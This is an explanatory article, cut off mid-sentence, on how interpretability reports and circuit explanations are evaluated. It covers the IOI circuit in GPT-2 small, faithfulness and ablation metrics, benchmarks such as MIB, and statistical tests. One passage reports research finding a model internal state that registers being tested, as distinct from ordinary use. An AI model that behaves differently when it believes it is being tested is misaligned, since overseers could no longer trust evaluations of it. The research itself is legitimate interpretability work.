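# Measuring how well interpretability reports explain neural network behaviour

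## What does an interpretability report claim, and what makes it a good explanation?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does its task well. No programmer writes the rules the network follows, so researchers try to work out afterwards what it computes. They often present their findings in an interpretability report, which describes which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, what those parts do, and which inputs the explanation covers.

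An interpretability report can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect by reading it. The author may have picked the wrong parts of the model, described the right parts incorrectly, or given a description that is true of the model but irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Researchers have developed several tests for these reports, and the right test depends on what the author has claimed.

### The parts of a transformer

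Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, so a higher logit means a more probable token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer works internally, and later work on circuits has built on this description. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each layer in turn reads the list at every position in the text, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and later layers can read whatever earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix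 converts the total into logits.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for each position it can read from. When the query and a key match well, the head reads strongly from that key's position, or "attends" to it. Separate matrices determine what the head copies, so where a head attends and what it copies need separate explanations. The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues had much less success explaining MLP layers than attention heads.

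An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes while processing an input. Researchers can read or overwrite any activation. Ablation means replacing a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Some reports describe features instead of heads. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge.

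### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

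A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names, strike out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues found this one by working backwards from the logits. At each stage they replaced one head's output with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed.

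| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to that following word and give the same repeat signal by another route |
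| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the repeat signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the name movers' job when researchers ablate those heads |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty for a mistake. The backup heads surprised them. They had expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

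Their account leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first does little harm, but ablating all of these later layers makes the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on components that nobody has explained. Even so, researchers still treat the circuit as a known mechanism and a standard test case for new methods, as in *ObserverBench* (2026).

### Four kinds of claim

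The IOI report bundles together four kinds of claim, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

A location claim is about where a computation happens, for example that 26 particular heads are mostly responsible for choosing the name. Researchers test it by ablating the parts outside the circuit, or the parts inside it, and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The claim can be true even if other sets of heads would also pass the test. For this reason, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "the IOI circuit" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

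A function claim is about what a part does, such as "The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to." Showing that a head matters does not establish its function. Wang and colleagues tested this claim by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in another model, Pythia-160M, which earlier researchers had described as a previous-token head in that model's IOI circuit. In 150 samples of varied text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This puts the label in doubt, although the head may well belong in the circuit.

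A combination claim describes how the parts work together, for example "The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, so that these attend to Mary and not to John." Researchers can test such a claim by changing what one part passes to another. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. They reversed each signal by swapping in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". The circuit therefore relies mainly on position, which a list of its heads would not show.

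A scope claim specifies the inputs for which the account holds, such as "The account covers sentences built from 15 templates, with two names, one of them repeated." Researchers test scope by trying other inputs. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They had suspected this weakness because of what they knew about the circuit, which counts in favour of their account. But they write that they do not fully understand what the model does on the altered sentences.

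A circuit's claimed scope can also be too broad within the templates. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the IOI circuit's choice of name with the model's on each prompt, while holding the heads outside the circuit at average values. The two agreed on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. An accurate scope claim for the circuit would have to add "when the model answers correctly".

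Interpretability papers rarely separate claims about location, function and scope. "Name mover heads copy the indirect object to the output" makes all three, the last implicitly. An experiment that supports one of them can easily seem to support all three.

### Criteria for a good explanation

The most general criterion is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Ablation tests of circuits mostly measure behavioural faithfulness.

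An invented example illustrates the narrower criteria of sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a small network flags emails as fraudulent. Parts A and B both detect the word "invoice", and the network flags the email if either one is active. An author reports that part A produces the behaviour. This report meets the sufficiency criterion, which requires the named parts to be enough to reproduce the behaviour, because the network still flags the right emails when B is ablated. It does not meet the necessity criterion, which requires the behaviour to change when the named parts are removed. If A is ablated, B still detects the word and the network flags the same emails.

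If the network instead flagged an email only when A detected "invoice" and B detected an unknown sender, the same report would have necessity but lack sufficiency. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the experiments for these two properties as two directions of patching. Researchers test necessity by running the model on a normal input and corrupting one part's activation. They test sufficiency by running it on a corrupted input and restoring that activation.

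Wang and colleagues worried about the either-or wiring because their backup heads behave much like part B. A researcher who found only A would have a working circuit but miss half the mechanism. The team therefore added a completeness criterion, under which the circuit and the model should still behave alike when researchers ablate the same parts in both. Ablating A breaks the one-part circuit but not the model, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

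A report that lists every part of the network would pass all of these tests without explaining anything. Minimality rules out such a report by requiring that no part of the circuit can be removed without loss. Either-or wiring is a problem for this test too. If the report lists both A and B, either can be removed without loss as long as the other stays, so a strict reader would remove one and make the report incomplete again. Wang and colleagues accept a part if removing it matters once some other set of parts is already gone. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a minimal explanation of average behaviour may omit a pathway that becomes active only on rare or hostile inputs, which matters for safety.

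An explanation is relevant if what it mentions affects the behaviour being explained. If the email network had a part C that detected French text but had no influence on the verdict, a report about C could be entirely true and still be useless to someone asking why an email was flagged. Zhao notes that researchers run this risk with features, because a feature whose top examples look coherent may play no role in the behaviour under study.

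A report can meet all of these conditions and still be unfaithful. Suppose a single part determines the verdict, and the author writes that it detects "invoice" when it responds to any word beginning with "inv". If "invoice" is the only such word in the test emails, every ablation gives the result the author expects. The location claim is true, but the error in the function claim would only show up in a test on emails with other "inv" words, such as "invitation".

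Even two tests of faithfulness can disagree about which explanation is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows this for explanations that pick out important words in the input. One standard measure is how little the model's score falls when only the chosen words are kept. Another is how much it falls when those words are deleted. Suppose an email has a fraud score of 1.0, where "invoice" and "payment" add 0.8 whether one or both appear, and "urgent" adds another 0.2. By the first measure, "invoice" is the better explanation, because keeping only that word leaves a score of 0.8, while keeping only "urgent" leaves 0.2. By the second, "urgent" is better, because deleting it lowers the score to 0.8, while deleting "invoice" leaves the score at 1.0.

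Neither measure contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring accuracy doesn't settle what the explanation is taken to claim, which comparisons bear on that claim, or how to combine the results. They think the intended use has to justify those choices. The same should apply to circuits, where "this circuit is faithful" means little until the author names the test.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

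Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

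Jacovi and Goldberg also show how a false explanation can look useful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though every highlight misstates what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' success nor readers' approval is evidence of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Simulatability, which is how well a reader given the explanation can predict the model's outputs, is a separate measure.

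A faithful report can also seem implausible. If the email network flagged messages because of a double space before the signature, many readers would find a faithful report of this absurd. They might well prefer a false report that it flagged messages for suspicious requests for money.

Circuit reports are vulnerable to this problem. The three-step account of IOI is plausible partly because it describes what a sensible person would do, and partly because the name "name mover" is easy to believe. But the evidence for the account comes from the copying scores and the swapped signals.

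What a report claims matters more when a method produces fluent prose. In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one copy of a model turns an activation into an English description and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good match shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, and that the text could still misdescribe what the activation does. The activation does clearly influence the output. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description and applied the resulting difference to the model, its planned rhyme changed about half the time. Other descriptions attribute to the model a belief that it is under test.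 Follow-up experiments confirmed that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would have given the same results, so whether "belief" is the right word remains open.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree, so that researchers can say an explanation is faithful enough to use for a particular model, task or region of inputs. They do not ask for perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is shorter than what it explains, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. A critic can always find such an input and declare the method unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive.

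## How do ablation tests measure a circuit?

In an ablation test, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The result is a score for the circuit's faithfulness. This score depends on how they switch off the other parts, which output they measure, and how large they let the circuit be.

### Running a test step by step

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to a later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Each node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes have added to the residual stream, so researchers can change what one node receives from another without changing the rest of the sum.

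The test needs pairs of prompts. For IOI, the clean prompt is the usual sentence about Mary and John. To make the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as the next word. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the intact model on both prompts. Record the logits for the clean prompt and every node's output for the corrupted one.
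2. Run the model on the clean prompt again, building each node's input edge by edge. For an edge in the circuit, use what the earlier node has computed in this run. For any other edge, use the stored output from the corrupted prompt.
3. Let each node compute its output from this mixed input and pass it on.
4. Compare the final logits with those of the intact model, and average over many pairs of prompts.

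Node v receives the sum of i·z + (1 − i)·z′ over all earlier nodes u, where z is u's output in the current run, z′ is u's stored output, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary run on the clean prompt if the circuit contains every edge, and is equivalent to a run on the corrupted prompt if it contains none.

Because the circuit recomputes in step 3, a gap early in the circuit disrupts everything computed after it. Hanna and colleagues saw this in a task where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". One fast method of choosing edges produced circuits that recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. The better methods all gave a high score to a single edge that the model needs for the task, from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

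This kind of replacement, overwriting an activation with its value from another run, is called activation patching. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the test of necessity noising, because it puts corrupted values into a clean run, and the test of sufficiency denoising. The four-step test applies noising to everything outside the circuit at once.

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, by patching one part at a time and keeping those with large effects. Backup heads can mislead this search by compensating for the patched part. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the IOI name movers, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, compared with 0.74 when they noised the backup name movers. They then repeated the measurement while holding sampled later heads at their clean values, so that these could not compensate. This time the name movers had the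 larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a head's output is about 5 on ordinary sentences and 6 when a name is repeated, so the extra 1 is the signal.

Zero ablation sets the output to 0. This assumes that 0 stands for "no information", but here it removes both the signal and the constant 5, which later parts may rely on. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for this reason and also found that it gave noisy results.

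Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This assumes that averaging keeps what is constant across the prompts and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would be 6 and the ablation would not remove the signal. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which would give 5. They also took each average within a single sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

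Resample ablation, or counterfactual ablation, uses the head's value on one particular corrupted prompt, as in the four steps above. Its advantage is that the head really produces this value, whereas it may never produce the average value. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use resampling for this reason in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They also point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. Resampling thus assumes that the two prompts differ only in the respect the researcher cares about.

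A circuit's score can change considerably with the type of ablation, so the score means little unless the report states which type was used. When researchers resample a part inside the circuit to learn what information it carries, they call this an interchange intervention.

### The faithfulness score

Mueller and colleagues turn the outcome of an ablation test into a single number:

F = (m_C − m_empty) / (m_M − m_empty)

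Here m is the mean logit difference over the test prompts. The subscripts stand for the circuit, the empty circuit (with every part ablated) and the full model. F is 0 if the circuit's mean logit difference equals the empty circuit's, and 1 if it equals the full model's.

In the IOI study, the full model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit had 3.10. If the empty circuit scored 0, F would be 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If the empty circuit scored 1.00, F would be (3.10 - 1.00) / (3.56 - 1.00) = 0.82, because 1.00 of the logit difference would be present without the circuit.

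F can also exceed 1. Suppose a researcher leaves the negative name movers out of the circuit. These heads lower the logit of the right name, so the circuit without them might score 4.20, compared with 3.56 for the full model. With an empty circuit at 0, F = 4.20 / 3.56 = 1.18. The circuit now does the task better than the model, which makes it a worse description of the model. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of image classifiers, counts any value above 1 as 1 because it is concerned with circuits that match the model's original behaviour. Under this cap, a circuit that outperforms the model gets the same score as one that matches it exactly.

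The logit difference also leaves out every word except the two names. Researchers can instead compare whole probability distributions with KL divergence. For one prompt, this is the sum over all words of p_M × ln(p_M / p_C), where p_M and p_C are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give the word. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Hanna and colleagues note that it works for any task, because nobody has to choose a right and a wrong answer.

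An invented vocabulary of three words shows how the two measures can disagree:

| | Mary | John | them | Logit difference (Mary − John) | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 3.22 | 0 |
| Circuit | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 3.22 | 0.15 |
| Empty circuit | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.28 |

By logit difference, F is exactly 1, although the model's most probable word is "Mary" and the circuit's is "them". Replacing m with KL divergence in the formula gives 1 − 0.15/0.28, or about 0.45. This version cannot exceed 1 because KL divergence is never negative, so overshooting always counts as an error.

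### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the plain gap |m_M − m_C|, without normalising by an empty circuit. The gap for their circuit was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers and with only two of the induction heads, and its gap was only 0.1. If faithfulness were the only criterion, this simpler circuit would have ranked higher despite being a less thorough account.

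Wang and colleagues designed the completeness test to catch this. If researchers remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, the gap between the two should stay small, whichever heads K contains. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues chose sets to test in three ways. They first removed random sets, then whole groups such as all the name movers. The gaps stayed small for their full circuit but were large for the simpler one. Finally, they built up K one head at a time, adding whichever head widened the gap most. The full circuit failed this test, the hardest of the three, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit's gaps were about as large. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what those sets had in common.

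Every head passed the minimality test, which requires that removing a head changes the logit difference after some other set of heads, K, has been removed. For some heads, though, the change was only about 1% of the model's original logit difference. The test is lenient because K can be chosen separately for each head.

Other papers use "completeness" differently. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines it as the share of the model's performance that remains after researchers remove the circuit, so lower is better. This tests whether the circuit is necessary, and it can be easy to pass. In one of the image models, removing the best feature circuits destroyed 99.6% of performance on average across circuit sizes, but removing random sets of features also destroyed 78.1%. Faithfulness scores separated the two much more clearly, at 94.1% for the best circuits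 and 30.2% for the random sets.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues give no rule for how large a gap is too large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) provides such rules as statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers reject only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

The test of behavioural preservation compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's chance of beating the model is within 0.1 of one half. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

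To test localisation, researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, in which case the remainder's score should be statistically independent of the full model's score across prompts. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence between the two scores, then shuffle their pairing many times to see how much dependence chance would produce.

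The minimality test compares each edge of a circuit with edges that do not matter. Shi and colleagues create these irrelevant edges by adding a random path to the circuit, then remove one of them and measure how much the score changes. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that, in over 90% of comparisons, removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does. If they reject this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, they conclude that the circuit has an unnecessary part.

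A circuit passes each test when the data do not overturn the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues tried the tests on six circuits, two of which were built into the model by design:

| Circuit | Task | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in (Tracr) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Built-in (Tracr) | Compute the proportion of "x" tokens | Pass | Pass | Pass |
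| Induction | Continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Give a war an end year later than its start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit's failure on preservation fits Wang and colleagues' own finding that it falls 13% short of the full model's performance. Its failure on minimality can be reconciled with their report that every head mattered, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues could remove other heads before testing a given head, whereas Shi and colleagues removed one edge from an otherwise intact circuit. An edge into a backup head could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half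 of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

A pass on the preservation or localisation test warrants some caution, because a circuit can also pass when the test is too weak to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests against random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary collections of parts. Surprisingly, for both tasks, ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating the whole model when they used resampling, but not when they used zero ablation. This is possibly because resampling everything amounts to an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt, while resampling only the circuit gives later parts a mixture of signals that they never normally receive. They conclude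 that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Comparing methods across circuit sizes

Larger circuits are usually more faithful, so a comparison between two methods for finding circuits can depend on the circuit size researchers choose. Mueller and colleagues therefore designed the circuit track of MIB to test each method at ten sizes. The method ranks all of a model's edges by importance. The benchmark's software then builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges, computes F for each by resample ablation, and plots F against size. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The official ranking uses a private test set.

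Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores from each curve because they found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is for researchers who want to find the parts that help the model do the task. It is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is for those who want to find every part with a strong effect, including parts that hurt performance, since these belong to the model's full algorithm. It is the area between the curve and the line F = 1, and 0 is best. If F were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which looks excellent, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. Leaving out the negative name movers would improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD.

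The methods differ mainly in how they estimate an edge's importance. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each edge. Attribution patching is much faster. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output score responds to small changes in that activation. This estimate is inaccurate where the gradient is near zero, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. The CMD scores below are selected from MIB's results, and a dash means that Mueller and colleagues did not run the method.

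| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

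Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Choosing whole nodes did badly, probably because each node counts as all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the size allowance. Exact patching was not reliably better than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of ablating single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many at once.

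These low CMD scores are less impressive than they look, because CMD measures area on a linear scale of circuit size. Circuits small enough for a person to study have up to 2% of the edges, so they cover only about 2% of that scale. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as the integrated-gradients method's score on IOI in GPT-2 small.

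### Changes on the leaderboard

In 2025, three teams entered the circuit track of a competition built on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method won on both CPR and CMD. Averaging the importance scores from several methods gave the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients alone. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

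Their tables also show how much the two aims can differ. On IOI in Gemma 2, the integrated-gradients method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. One series of circuits cannot produce both figures, because a curve with an average height of 3.20 must be at least 2.20 away from 1 on average. The two figures presumably come from selecting edges in two ways from the same edge scores. Hanna and colleagues explain that picking the edges with the most positive effects makes a circuit perform better, while ranking edges by the absolute size of their effects keeps the harmful ones in.

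In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that RelP, a modified gradient method, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the original MIB results. The largest change came in September, when the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a ranking by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, ablates everything ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer.

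A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because large overshoots at some circuit sizes can cancel out failures at others, and because big circuits dominate the area. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because F must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. Arora and colleagues propose a compactness score, the share of prompts where the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count for more.

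In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used MIB's public test data to compare their own method, JuntaLearner, with the node circuits that Arora and colleagues had published using Matryoshka attribution. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and task, CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution, which is worse than the roughly 0.7 that random edge rankings get in MIB's own results. Most of Matryoshka attribution's advantage in CPR was overshoot, although its circuits also recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. The comparison did not include the edge circuits that lead the official ranking, so it does not show how those would score on CMD. Still, first place on CPR is only weak evidence that a method's circuits behave like the model, though it is evidence that the method finds parts that push towards the right answer.

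### Models with a known mechanism

All these scores compare a circuit's outputs with the model's, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary model. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, lets researchers build a model whose circuit they do know. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a programming language for operations that a transformer can perform, and Tracr compiles it into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which parts carry out each step. Shi and colleagues checked their three tests on two Tracr models, and both built-in circuits passed all of them. This shows that a circuit can meet such strict standards, but only for models built to have a clean one.

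InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) supplies models trained to implement a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues followed that approach for MIB and trained a model with a known IOI circuit. They could then measure directly how well each method identifies the true edges, using the probability that a random edge inside the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and the best method, a version of integrated gradients, reached 0.81.

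The ranking of methods on this model differs from the ranking by CMD. Exact patching had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small but scored 0.28 here, well below chance. Attribution patching with mean ablation scored 0.78, ahead of the integrated-gradients method, which performed best overall but scored 0.71 here. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching had the worse CMD of the two (0.29 compared with 0.03). These scores come from different models, so they are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the right edges.

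## Can a circuit pass ablation tests and still misdescribe the model?

Yes, and researchers have documented several ways this happens. In an ablation test, they overwrite the other parts of the model and usually judge the circuit by its average success on one kind of prompt. A circuit can do well under those conditions even if the unmodified model works differently.

### How much the method changes the score

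Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took three published circuits and tested them again with different ablation methods. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole attention heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
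- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. They got this figure by replacing the outputs of nodes with mean values, while keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the median score rose to well over 100%. They found this worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges, so ablating edges tests the claim more closely. Scores fell when they used resampled values instead of means, and when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies.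 Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since neither prompt in this example is close to 100%. In the real data, the scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual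 prompts.

The other two circuits were just as sensitive. The docstring circuit scored much better under edge ablation with mean values than with resampled ones. It scored poorly when Miller and colleagues kept its heads only at the positions named in the published account, which suggests that the heads matter at other positions too. In the third task, a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement values come from an athlete who plays a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This does not refute the original paper, because its aim was to find where the model recalls the fact, and the circuit was not presented as complete.

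Miller and colleagues show that the true circuit can depend on the type of ablation, so recovering it is not an independent test of which method is best. They used a Tracr model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens in a sequence. One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions to an attention head. Because those positions are the same for every input, resampling preserves the information and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information, so the edge has to be included. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and penalised three automated methods that search by resampling. Miller and colleagues instead treated the resampling circuit as correct and adapted two of the methods to work with edges, as the third already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

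A high score is therefore evidence that the named parts are sufficient for whatever part of the task the ablation leaves for them to do. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide which part that should be. They could use zero ablation to study how GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next, or mean ablation to take that for granted and study how the model picks between the names.

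### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the scores sometimes rank competing circuits in the wrong order, so they are not always reliable even for comparing circuits.

They always compare two circuits of the same size, so that neither benefits from containing more of the model. Each circuit gets two scores, on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first, F, is its faithfulness under a chosen type of ablation. This is the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The other, Q, is the percentage of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, Q is the percentage of valid answers instead. If B is the circuit with the better Q and W the one with the worse, misranking means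 that

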